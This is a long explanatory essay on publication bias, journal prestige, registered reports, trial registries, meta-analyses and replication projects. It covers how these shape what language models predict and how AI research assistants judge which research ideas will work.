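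Experienced bidders sometimes avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than their estimates suggest. Young and colleagues ask whether senior scientists discount high-profile papers in the same way, but leave the question open. An ideal predictor could believe that a reported result is inflated, but the paper it writes would still contain the inflated number.

### When acclaim is good evidence

Unlike an effect size, a proposed solution to a hard problem is either right or wrong. Suppose researchers make 10,000 attempts at such a problem, 1% of them are right, and reviewers hail 90% of the right attempts and 5% of the wrong ones as breakthroughs. The reviewers would hail 90 right papers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the hailed papers would be right.

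In terms of odds, with *h*₁ for the share of right attempts that reviewers hail and *h*₀ for the share of wrong ones:

odds that a hailed paper is right = odds that any attempt is right × (*h*₁ / *h*₀)

Asking for a hailed paper helps whenever *h*₁ is larger than *h*₀. In the example, *h*₁ is 18 times *h*₀, which raises the chance of a right answer from 1% to 15%, but a reader who trusted the acclaim would still be wrong most of the time. The next table keeps the 90 right papers and varies how often reviewers hail wrong ones.

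| Share of wrong attempts hailed | Wrong papers hailed | Hailed papers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 2% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 4% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 90% |

If reviewers recognised every right attempt but still hailed 5% of the wrong ones, the share of hailed papers that are right would rise only from 15% to 17%. When right answers are this rare, that share depends mostly on how well reviewers reject wrong ones. A hailed paper can even be less likely to be right than an attempt picked at random. If reviewers prefer exciting mistakes to dull truths, and hail 20% of the wrong attempts but only 10% of the right ones, just 0.5% of the hailed papers will be right.

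The extra endorsements that Hubinger and colleagues suggest could help a great deal if they are independent. If a second panel is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, 77% of the papers that both panels endorse will be right. If the second panel also endorses half of the wrong papers that the first endorsed, the figure is only 25%. Experts who share the same training and assumptions are likely to share some mistakes, so ten endorsements from one school of thought may be little better evidence than one.

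The 15% figure also assumes that the predictor can write both kinds of hailed paper in the right proportions. A model that can't solve the problem can still imitate a paper that convinced reviewers without being right, so its success rate could be much lower. A model that can solve the problem might find the right answer half the time when trained to aim for it, but only 15% of the time when faithfully predicting a hailed paper. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that prompts set in the present can't draw out an ability that no plausible present-day author has.

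Mathematicians can avoid relying on unreliable reviewers by writing proofs in a formal language. A computer program can then check every step, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table or better, although someone must still check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. The user has to run the checker on the model's output, because writing in the prompt that the proof passed is only another observation conditional. But a prompt for acclaimed work could still shorten the search. If it raised the share of correct attempts from 1% to 15%, the average number of attempts needed to find a proof that passes would fall from 100 to six or seven.

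### Do prestigious journals publish more reliable work?

Most sciences have no such checker, so we have to estimate their reviewers' accuracy from data. Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, collects studies from several fields that compare journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Impact factor has many flaws as a measure of quality, but it closely matches scientists' own ranking of journals.

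The result closest to the winner's curse comes from 81 studies of links between particular genes and psychiatric traits. Studies in higher-ranked journals had smaller samples and overestimated the links more, compared with the pooled evidence. Models of molecular structures in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* were below the average quality across journals, even after allowing for the difficulty of the work. Reports of animal experiments in higher-ranked journals were less likely to mention that animals were assigned to groups at random. Statistical power was unrelated to journal rank in one analysis of neuroscience studies, and tended to be lower in higher-ranked journals in another that also covered psychology.

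Some of the evidence favours the prestigious journals. They publish fewer duplicated images, a sign of carelessness or fraud, and two of four studies in medicine found that papers in these journals met more of the criteria for good clinical evidence. Brembs concludes that, on the most cautious reading of the data, reliability does not depend on the journal. The studies measure different things, and researchers may have assigned subjects at random without reporting it. But if prestigious journals were much better at rejecting wrong results, at least some of these comparisons should have shown it clearly.

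A larger analysis gives more support to the case for stricter review. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used software to recalculate 667,208 statistical tests from 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience. Errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant fell from about 4 per 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors to just under 2 per 100 in those with the highest. One of the studies in Brembs's review had found the opposite, but it covered only 18 journals. Most of the improvement came at the bottom of the ranking, and journals with an impact factor above 2 hardly differed. A prompt that names any reasonably established journal might therefore get most of the benefit of careful checking.

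Dougherty and Horne also calculated how strongly each significant result supported its hypothesis, and found that higher-ranked journals did not have stronger evidence, despite having fewer errors. If a hypothesis started at even odds, a typical significant result would raise its probability to about 90% in the lowest-ranked journals and about 87% in the highest-ranked. In a separate set of 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded, findings from higher-ranked journals tended to fail more often, but the evidence for this was inconclusive.

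These comparisons are only between journals, so they do not show how journal articles compare with forum posts or advertisements. Asking for a scientific paper could still be a good idea even if naming *Nature* adds nothing.

### Interest and reliability

Prestigious journals also look for surprising results, which are less likely to be true. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 10% were true and 64% of the positive results were right. If only 2% of the surprising claims a journal prefers are true, the same standard of evidence would make only 25% of the positive results right. The journal would need to demand much stronger evidence to be as reliable as an ordinary one, and Dougherty and Horne's figures suggest that high-ranking journals don't demand it.

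Reviewers may even relax their standards for interesting papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, drawn from leading psychology and economics journals, *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had been cited 153 more times on average than those that replicated, or about 16 more times a year. Before the replications, experts had bet on the outcomes and predicted them fairly well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers can often see that a result is shaky but accept it because it is interesting. They note that their data can't establish this. If they are right, registered reports would remove part of the temptation to accept shaky results, because reviewers judge only the study's plan.

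Other evidence is less favorable to experts. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* found that human and machine predictions of replicability had a median correlation of only 0.23 with the outcomes. Reviewers who are also looking for novelty and importance may be no better at picking out reliable findings.

The link between citations and failure to replicate is also less certain than the title of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's paper suggests. In Dougherty and Horne's larger, partly overlapping set of replications, citations did not predict whether a study replicated. The pattern is reversed in systems biology, where researchers can rerun published computer models. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that papers from 2013 to 2020 received about 30% more citations if their models were reproducible. This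 may be because scientists who try to build on a published model soon find out whether it runs, whereas those who cite a psychology experiment seldom repeat it.

Lasting fame is a better sign that a paper is reliable than fame at publication, but only if someone has checked the work since. Young and colleagues describe a review of the 49 most-cited papers on medical treatments from 1990 to 2004. By 2005, later research had contradicted the findings, or shown that the effects were exaggerated, for a quarter of the randomised trials and five of the six non-randomised studies. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited studies, only 24 of which had a suitable replication. A prompt for a celebrated clinical paper could therefore easily select one that nobody has tested again.

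Even a failed replication may leave little trace in later text. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations of papers that failed to replicate mentioned the failure. They saw no significant change in how often these papers were cited afterwards, but had only a few years of data. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers for longer and estimated an average citation decline of 14%, which grew with time. So the scientific record corrects itself, but slowly. A prompt for a textbook from 2050 would benefit from these corrections only if the model could predict that far ahead, rather than just writing today's text with a later date.

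### How venue names affect current models

Several experiments show that the name of a journal or university can change a model's judgement of quality. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to score imaginary candidates for jobs, scholarships, loans and grants out of 10. The candidates differed only in their name, their university and the journal in which they had published. Those with a paper in *Nature* scored 1.9 points higher on average than those with a paper in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. The difference between MIT and the University of Guayaquil was only 0.3 points. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a similar test in which a model reviewed identical manuscripts with different author names and affiliations. In every field, the model gave lower quality scores to manuscripts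 from less prestigious institutions.

A higher score for the *Nature* author is not necessarily a mistake, since getting a paper into *Nature* is hard and is some evidence about a job candidate. It is less clear why the paper should matter for a business loan. With the manuscripts, the model was given the work itself, so it had less reason to rely on the address.

Prestige seems to matter much less when a model has to judge a factual claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims about science, medicine, law and general knowledge. They drew on 480 venues in four tiers of prestige and tested seven models. With invented citations, error rates differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between tiers, and no model became steadily more or less accurate as prestige increased. The presence of a citation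 mattered more. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate by 3 to 22 points, depending on the model. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, which might make a careful human reader suspicious too, but real citations also made six of the seven models less accurate on true claims.

None of these experiments asked a model to write the paper. A closer test would have a base model continue the abstracts of replicated findings under the name of either a famous journal or an ordinary one. If the famous name raises the predicted effects further above the replication results, the prompt is selecting for the winner's curse. Researchers could also vary the stated number of participants to see whether the model predicts smaller and more accurate effects for larger studies.

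The best evidence that source labels can improve answers comes from models trained with the kind of metadata that Hubinger and colleagues recommend. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. Starting a prompt with wikipedia.org then made toxic output several times less likely. Starting it with factquizmaster.com, an address the researchers invented, raised accuracy on commonsense questions by 6 percentage points. The model couldn't have learned how accurate that site was, so it must have responded to the words in the name.

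That is encouraging for questions whose answers are common in the training text, where the label only has to bring out what the model has learned. It is weaker evidence about new research, for which the model has no stored answer. It is unclear why the addresses help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label in models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the benefit of web addresses did not come from the topic or format they indicate. Labels made the models easier to steer, but the paper warns that this could also make it easier to produce untruthful text.

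## Do registered reports, registries, meta-analyses and replications give a truer picture?

A user could ask a predictor for a kind of document whose publication depends less on the result, instead of naming a famous journal. Journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the findings, and regulators keep files on failed drug trials, so both sources contain far more null results than ordinary papers do. Large projects that replicate published studies find much smaller effects than the original studies did. Meta-analyses combine many studies and often keep their bias. In all four cases people still choose which ideas to test, so none of these documents gives the success rate of research ideas in general.

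### Registered reports

Journals judge registered reports only on the study plan, so these papers avoid most selection based on results. Editors can't reject a paper for finding no effect, and authors have little reason to abandon a null result or reanalyse their data until something becomes significant.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. They consider it plausible that the format reduced publication bias, false positives from flexible analysis, or both.

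Researchers may also choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports. Those who expect a null result gain the most from a promise to publish it, and the format suits those who want to recheck a finding they doubt. But riskier hypotheses can't easily account for the 96% share of positive results. Without selection, the share would be that high only if about 96% of the hypotheses were true and the tests almost never missed a real effect, and few psychologists would claim either.

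The estimated strength of publication bias depends on how much the hypotheses in registered reports and ordinary papers differ. If the studies behind ordinary papers would also have come out positive 44% of the time, positive results must have been about 31 times as likely as null ones to be published. If ordinary authors choose safer hypotheses that succeed 70% of the time, the factor is about 10, and at 90% it is still nearly 3. Andrews and Kasy used replications to estimate a factor of over 30 for experimental economics and psychology. That suggests riskier hypotheses are not the main reason registered reports have fewer positive results, although the two sets of studies differ.

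A predictor asked for a registered report in psychology should therefore write a null result more often than a positive one. It should also predict smaller effects, because estimates are published whether or not they are significant, which removes the main source of the winner's curse. The remaining selection is among questions, since researchers choose which ideas to submit and reviewers can reject a plan that seems dull or hopeless. A request for a registered report also implies that somebody thought the hypothesis suited the format, which may be evidence against the hypothesis.

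### Registries and regulators' files

A trial registry records that a study exists and what its primary outcome is, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. If researchers register before they see the data, they can't hide the study completely or quietly replace a disappointing outcome with a better one, though they can still fail to publish the results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

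Selective publication probably can't explain the change, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size whatever the result. Kaplan and Irvin think that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

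Other things changed around 2000 too. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo hardly moved, so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall in successes, but they note that fewer effective heart drugs were in development. The outcomes in their list of trials also differ. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, whereas most of the later trials counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks, which are harder to prevent. But the gap remains among trials whose main outcome was death or a serious illness, where 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit and only 1 of the 21 later ones did. Registration is a likely cause of the fall, but comparing two periods can't show how much of it registration caused.

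Regulators' files go further because they include the results. A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must submit its trial protocols in advance and report all the results. The earlier figures for 74 antidepressant trials come from *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), which compared the FDA's reviews with the journals. The trials had a success rate of 94% according to the published papers and 51% according to the FDA. The journals also made the drugs look 32% more effective, with an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

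Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, did the same for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Half of the trials had succeeded, and all 15 successes appeared in journals as successes. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared as failures, compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs, and six were never published. One paper combined the remaining two, used a different method for handling patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit in its abstract. It gave the separate null results on the fifth page of its results section. With the original method, the combined benefit would have been 0.10 standard deviations and not significant.

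Across the four newer drugs, the average benefit was 0.29 standard deviations in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files. The exaggeration was half as large as before, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. They credit the improvement partly to rules that require registration, but all of the drugs date from 2013 or earlier. They also note that the US government had left over $5 billion in fines for unreported trials uncollected, so a registry entry may still lack results years after a trial ends.

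In fields where large registered trials are normal, an ordinary journal article may already be a good document to ask for. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals between 2010 and 2025. The result for the primary outcome was not significant in 25 of them.

A language model continuing an FDA review of an antidepressant would describe about half of the trials as failures. That is accurate for approved antidepressants but not for all the compounds that companies tried. The studies behind that figure used the files of approved drugs, which avoids publication bias but not survivorship bias. A registry also lists the trials of abandoned drugs, so a model prompted for a registry entry with results would reflect more of the failures, if it has seen enough such entries to predict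 them well.

### Pooling the published studies

A meta-analysis combines the estimates from several studies into an average, usually giving larger studies more weight. This reduces chance error, but it can't reduce an error that all the estimates share. Suppose, as before, that a letter raises turnout by 2 percentage points, each study compares 1,000 people who got the letter with 1,000 who didn't, and journals print only significant gains. The average published gain will be about 5.5 points. A meta-analysis of 25 such papers will give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.7 to 6.4 points. More papers would narrow the interval around the same wrong average. If journals also printed a tenth of the remaining results, the average would fall to about 4 points, which is twice the true effect.

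If analysts knew that journals printed one null result in ten, they could count each printed null result ten times and recover the 2 points. In practice they have to estimate how likely journals are to print each kind of result. Some methods compare the number of results on either side of the significance threshold, as Andrews and Kasy did. Others use the fact that a small study needs a large estimate to reach significance. The table shows what happens to the turnout letter when journals print only significant gains.

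| People in each group | Standard error | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 4,000 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 16,000 | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |

Analysts can fit a line through such results and extend it to estimate what a study with no chance error would find. With one study of each size, and more weight on the larger ones, the estimate is 0.9 points if the line is based on the standard error and 1.9 if it is based on the square of the standard error. Researchers use both methods, and someone who didn't know that the true effect was 2 points might find it hard to choose between them.

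Corrections for publication bias also disagree when applied to real studies. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), a blog post on research methods, says that meta-analyses using several methods often produce inconsistent results and reach no clear conclusion. But correction can still change an estimate greatly. The post gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that exerting willpower leaves people with less of it afterwards. A simple meta-analysis put the effect at 0.6 standard deviations, while a corrected one and good replications suggest less than 0.1.

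Sometimes the published studies show no sign of the bias. All 12 older antidepressants appeared less effective in the FDA's data than in the journals, by 10% to 41%. Yet *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no visible tendency for the smaller published trials to show larger benefits. A check based on study size can miss selection if the trials are similar in size, or if authors choose favourable outcomes in large and small trials alike.

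Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, compared 17 psychology meta-analyses with large multi-laboratory replications on the same topics. The meta-analyses covered more than 370,000 participants, but 12 of the 17 differed significantly from the replication, and on average their effects were about three times as large. The 2020 journal version has 15 pairs and about the same ratio, according to Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. Publication bias may not explain all of the difference, because a meta-analysis covers many versions of an experiment, which researchers often adapt to their own participants, while laboratories in a joint replication usually all follow the same script.

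Asking a model for a meta-analysis mainly protects against a single unusual study. To get a less biased estimate, the user would have to specify where the data should come from. For the older antidepressants, the same pooling method gives an effect of 0.41 standard deviations with journal data and 0.31 with the FDA's data.

### Repeating published studies

Large replication projects undo much of the selection on results. The teams fix their plans in advance, recruit enough people to detect the original effect, and report whatever they find. The Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original results, 97% were significant, compared with 36% of the replications. The replications' effects were on average half as large as the originals.

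A newer project was part of SCORE, a US government programme that tested the credibility of research across the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 49% of its 164 papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. In about 10% of papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction. Replication rates ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of judging success. The highest rate came from pooling the original result with the new one, which keeps the original's bias in the average.

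Replicators could distort these rates by choosing findings that they doubt or that are cheap to test. The SCORE team limited this by drawing papers at random, but practical constraints then removed most of them. Of 1,500 eligible papers, researchers started work on 198 and finished 164. The success rate among those started would have been 58% if all 34 unfinished papers had replicated and 41% if none had. Psychology made up 35% of the finished papers but only 24% of the original sample. Weighting each discipline by its original share raises the success rate only from 49% to 50%. These calculations don't cover the 1,302 papers that nobody tried to repeat, which may include much of the most expensive research.

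A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since the new study may have differed in a way that mattered. Replication Index took 222 significant findings that other researchers had tried to replicate and estimated from the published statistics, after correcting for the preference for significant results, that 68% should replicate. Only 42% did, even though many replications used larger samples. Either the original researchers had exaggerated their results in ways the method doesn't capture, or some effects changed with the setting. A predictor that corrected only for the preference for significant results could therefore still overestimate how likely a finding is to replicate.

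A user who asks for a report from a large replication project should get a failed replication about half the time. Replicators in these projects mostly start with positive published findings, which have already passed one test, so their success rate is not an estimate of how many of researchers' hypotheses are true. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, only 10% were true, but almost perfectly powered replications of the 125 positive results would succeed about 65% of the time.

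### Writing a replication or reading one

Asking a model to write a registered report, registry entry, meta-analysis or replication can change the average result it writes, but gives it no new evidence about a particular claim. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. A real replication with 95% power and a 5% false positive rate should raise that probability to 95% if it succeeds and lower it to 5% if it fails. If the model writes the replication itself, half of its attempts will report success and half will report failure, because they are based only on its original 50%, so an invented result should not change the model's estimate.

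A user could still estimate the probability a model assigns to a claim from the replications it invents, by allowing for statistical power and false positives. If the model gives the claim a 20% chance, about 23% of its invented replications should succeed, whereas its imitations of ordinary abstracts might nearly all report success. But the prompt also implies that somebody thought the claim worth replicating, which the model might treat as evidence that the finding was famous or suspicious. Asking for the probability directly and checking such answers against real outcomes would often be simpler.

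Giving the model the real documents has a more obvious benefit. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) uses ego depletion as an example. An AI system that looked for ways to improve self-control and found only the early papers would see a coherent body of positive evidence. If it also found the large 2016 replication, it would learn that many laboratories working together had found little support for the effect. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, but the two sets of documents do differ.

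None of the studies discussed here tests whether the document format alone makes a model's answers more accurate. Researchers could test this using claims whose replications appeared after a base model's training data ended. The model would continue each claim as an ordinary abstract, a registered report and a replication, and researchers would compare the invented results with the real ones. They would also need to check whether the format helps the model distinguish sound claims from unsound ones, because a format that just made it predict failure more often for all claims could still bring the success rate in its invented results closer to the real rate.

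### Predicting which findings will replicate

Researchers have tested whether models can identify findings that will fail to replicate, but these tests usually don't vary the type of document. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models answer the questions from 14 studies in place of human participants. Nine of the studies had replicated with people and five had not. The researchers counted a study as predicted to replicate if the simulated answers showed a significant effect in the original direction.

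The best-known result is an F1 score of 0.77 for Mistral 7B, a small open model. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted successes that really replicated, with recall, the share of real successes that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mistral gave usable answers for 11 studies, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.71, which implies that 7 of the 11 had replicated. Predicting success every time would have given an F1 score of 0.78, slightly above Mistral's 0.77. Mistral had higher accuracy, with 8 correct predictions instead of 7, but a difference of one study is very weak evidence that it predicts better.

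The models' high precision may also be partly an artefact. They often gave nearly identical answers, so no effect could be calculated, and Saynova and colleagues counted these cases as predicted failures. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore correctly predict every failed replication, even with no information about psychology. In other cases, low variation in the answers produced effects of up to 21.6 standard deviations, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2. The replications had also been public since 2018, so their results may have been in the models' training data.

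In a larger test, SCORE, two methods of collecting human forecasts predicted replication correctly 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Three teams built automated systems for the same task. *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems gave scores somewhat like those of human experts but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

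The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that helped run SCORE, then opened the problem to the public through its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). In the first round, teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and *p*-value. They could use language models or any other automated method, and they trained on hundreds of earlier replication outcomes. The organisers scored predictions with the Brier score, on which always answering 50% gets 0.25. The table compares the three rounds, using each team's best entry.

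| Round | Claims tested | Claims that replicated | Teams better than 0.25 | Success rate of lowest-rated fifth | Success rate of highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points below the highest-rated fifth | 4 points above the lowest-rated fifth |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 29% | 61% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on these two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first to 63% in the second. Before the second round, the organisers gave the teams the outcomes of the first. Both sets of outcomes came from SCORE, so the teams could learn from results very similar to the ones they had to predict. Seven of the 15 teams were also new, so the extra outcomes may not explain all of the improvement. The preprint describes the best entries as level with or ahead of earlier attempts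 to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. The systems still ranked the claims fairly well, but their probabilities were less accurate, and the claims they gave the highest probabilities replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had got used to the higher success rates of the earlier rounds, though it warns that 41 claims are too few for strong conclusions. Before that round, it had said that automated predictions would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a workable way of assessing research.

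## What do missing failed experiments do to AI research assistants?

AI research assistants are language models that suggest research ideas, write code, run experiments and draft papers. They produce more ideas than their users can test, so users need a way to predict which ones will work. Language models can make these predictions, but they have learned mostly from papers about ideas that did work. Machine learning is a convenient field for studying this problem because its papers compare methods by score and its experiments are fairly easy to repeat. Models can learn to pick the stronger of two published machine learning methods, but it is much less clear whether they can recognise the kind of idea that researchers try and abandon.

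### Why machine learning papers rarely record failure

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and compares its scores on benchmarks (standard tests) with those of existing methods. In *Position*, which urges the field to publish more negative results, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) count a result as negative if the new method does not do significantly better than existing ones on relevant problems. Conferences tell reviewers to judge a paper's novelty, significance and relevance, but Karl and colleagues think the score has become a stand-in for these qualities because it is easier to measure. Researchers who expect to be judged by the score quickly abandon a method that doesn't beat the best existing one. Few of them register their plans in advance, so there is usually no public record of the abandoned work.

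Other researchers may then waste time and computing power on the same idea. A useless idea can also be published as a success if enough groups try it. If 20 groups test it independently, and each has a 5% chance of getting a positive result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a positive result to publish.

AI assistants could make such repetition more common, because different models tend to suggest similar things. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses that would extend 102 published papers. They measured how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained. Ten hypotheses from one model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas for materials papers and 2.6 for biology papers. Ten hypotheses from ten different models contained only 3.6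 and 3.1. If a common suggestion has already failed in an unpublished experiment, many assistants could send their users back to it.

### Beating a weak competitor

Authors also choose the baselines and often run them themselves. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined papers that try to use machine learning to get good enough solutions to the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods can. They found 82 papers, available by April 2023, that compared the two approaches on speed or computation used. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard method and four reported doing worse.

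McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 claims against two rules. A fair comparison must hold either accuracy or running time equal, because a standard solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. The comparison must also use a standard method that is efficient for the equation in question. Sixty of the papers (79%) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven of them. One machine learning solver went from 12 times faster than its competitor to between 35 and 500 times slower. Another was still faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems for these ten, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the rest of the field.

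When a method beats a weak baseline, anyone who repeats the experiment with that baseline will get the same result, so neither a replication nor the distribution of *p*-values would expose the problem. But the papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, so a model could learn to treat a thousandfold speedup as a warning sign.

McGreivy and Hakim also estimated how often authors leave out an unfavourable comparison. They randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know are slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Only 8% of these papers mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned them anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. A favourable comparison was about ten times as likely to reach the abstract as an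 unfavourable one, the same ratio as in the earlier example of 1,000 studies. Selective reporting may not explain all of this difference, since authors who know their technique is slow may be interested in its other uses.

### Learning which idea wins

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model on papers like these to predict which of two ideas would work better. They used another model to extract methods and scores from conference papers, then paired methods that appeared in the same paper. Comparing scores across papers would have been unreliable, because research groups prepare data and tune their methods differently. Each pair had to share at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that scored higher on most of them. The model received descriptions of the two ideas and the benchmarks, but no results.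 They took descriptions of baselines from the papers that first proposed them, because authors often describe competing methods briefly or unfavourably.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 of these pairs and gave it a tool that searched for related papers published before June 2024. In every test pair, at least one idea was newer than that cutoff.

| Test | Pairs | Fine-tuned system | Comparison |
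|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% for GPT-4.1 with the search tool but no fine-tuning |
| Published ideas about language models | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | None |

Other leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, also scored only slightly above 50% without fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but under their scoring rule, the score from guessing depends on how a model guesses. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted the answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first idea would score zero. A model that picked an idea at random and chose it again after the swap would score 50%. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on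 80% of the pairs, it must have been right on about 65% of those. The untuned models may therefore have been better at judging research ideas than their scores suggest, and fine-tuning may have partly taught them to choose the same idea both times.

The search tool helped only when it supplied more than abstracts. On a sample of 600 pairs, untuned GPT-4.1 scored 42% without the tool, 39% when it read the abstracts of related papers, and 53% when it read summaries of the full text. Abstracts also pushed it towards older ideas. Wen and colleagues point out that abstracts omit details such as how a method compared with particular baselines, or how much worse it performed without one of its parts. The full text of a paper therefore reports some of the failures that its abstract leaves out.

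The comparison with experts is less decisive than the percentages suggest. Of 45 pairs, the system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22. The uncertainty range for the system's score is about 50% to 77%. Counting only the best-scoring expert on each topic raises the experts' total to 27, although choosing them after the test inflates that number.

### What the winners' own papers can teach

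Each of these papers reports a method that did worse than another, so the training data do contain failures of a kind. But nearly all of these weaker methods had already been published, usually because they had once beaten something else. A new idea that lost to every baseline would seldom have become a paper. The model can therefore learn how this year's successes differ from those of earlier years, but it sees few of the ideas that never succeeded.

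The labels also make it easy for a model to score well without understanding the ideas. Authors almost always report that their own method won, so a model that could tell which of the two ideas was the authors' own would usually be right. Wen and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. Because the authors' method is normally newer than its baselines, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won with its accuracy on pairs where the older one won. The two accuracies differed little, which rules out a simple preference for novelty. The researchers also added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas. The system's accuracy held up, so it was evidently not relying on prestige.

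Neither test shows whether the system identifies the authors' own method by other means. The benchmarks in the question are one possible clue, because authors choose benchmarks that suit their method. In another check, which fits this explanation, the system was right 81% of the time when the winning idea was more closely tailored to a particular task or field, and 62% of the time when it wasn't. But tailored methods may work better on the tasks they were made for, so this result does not prove that the system used a shortcut. Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it used misleading features.

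The tests also treat the papers' results as correct. Suppose fair comparisons would reverse a fifth of the reported outcomes, and the system's mistakes were unrelated to which outcomes were reversed. A system that predicted 77% of the reported outcomes would then be right about only 66% of the outcomes under fair comparison. A system that had learned which baselines authors like to beat could do worse.

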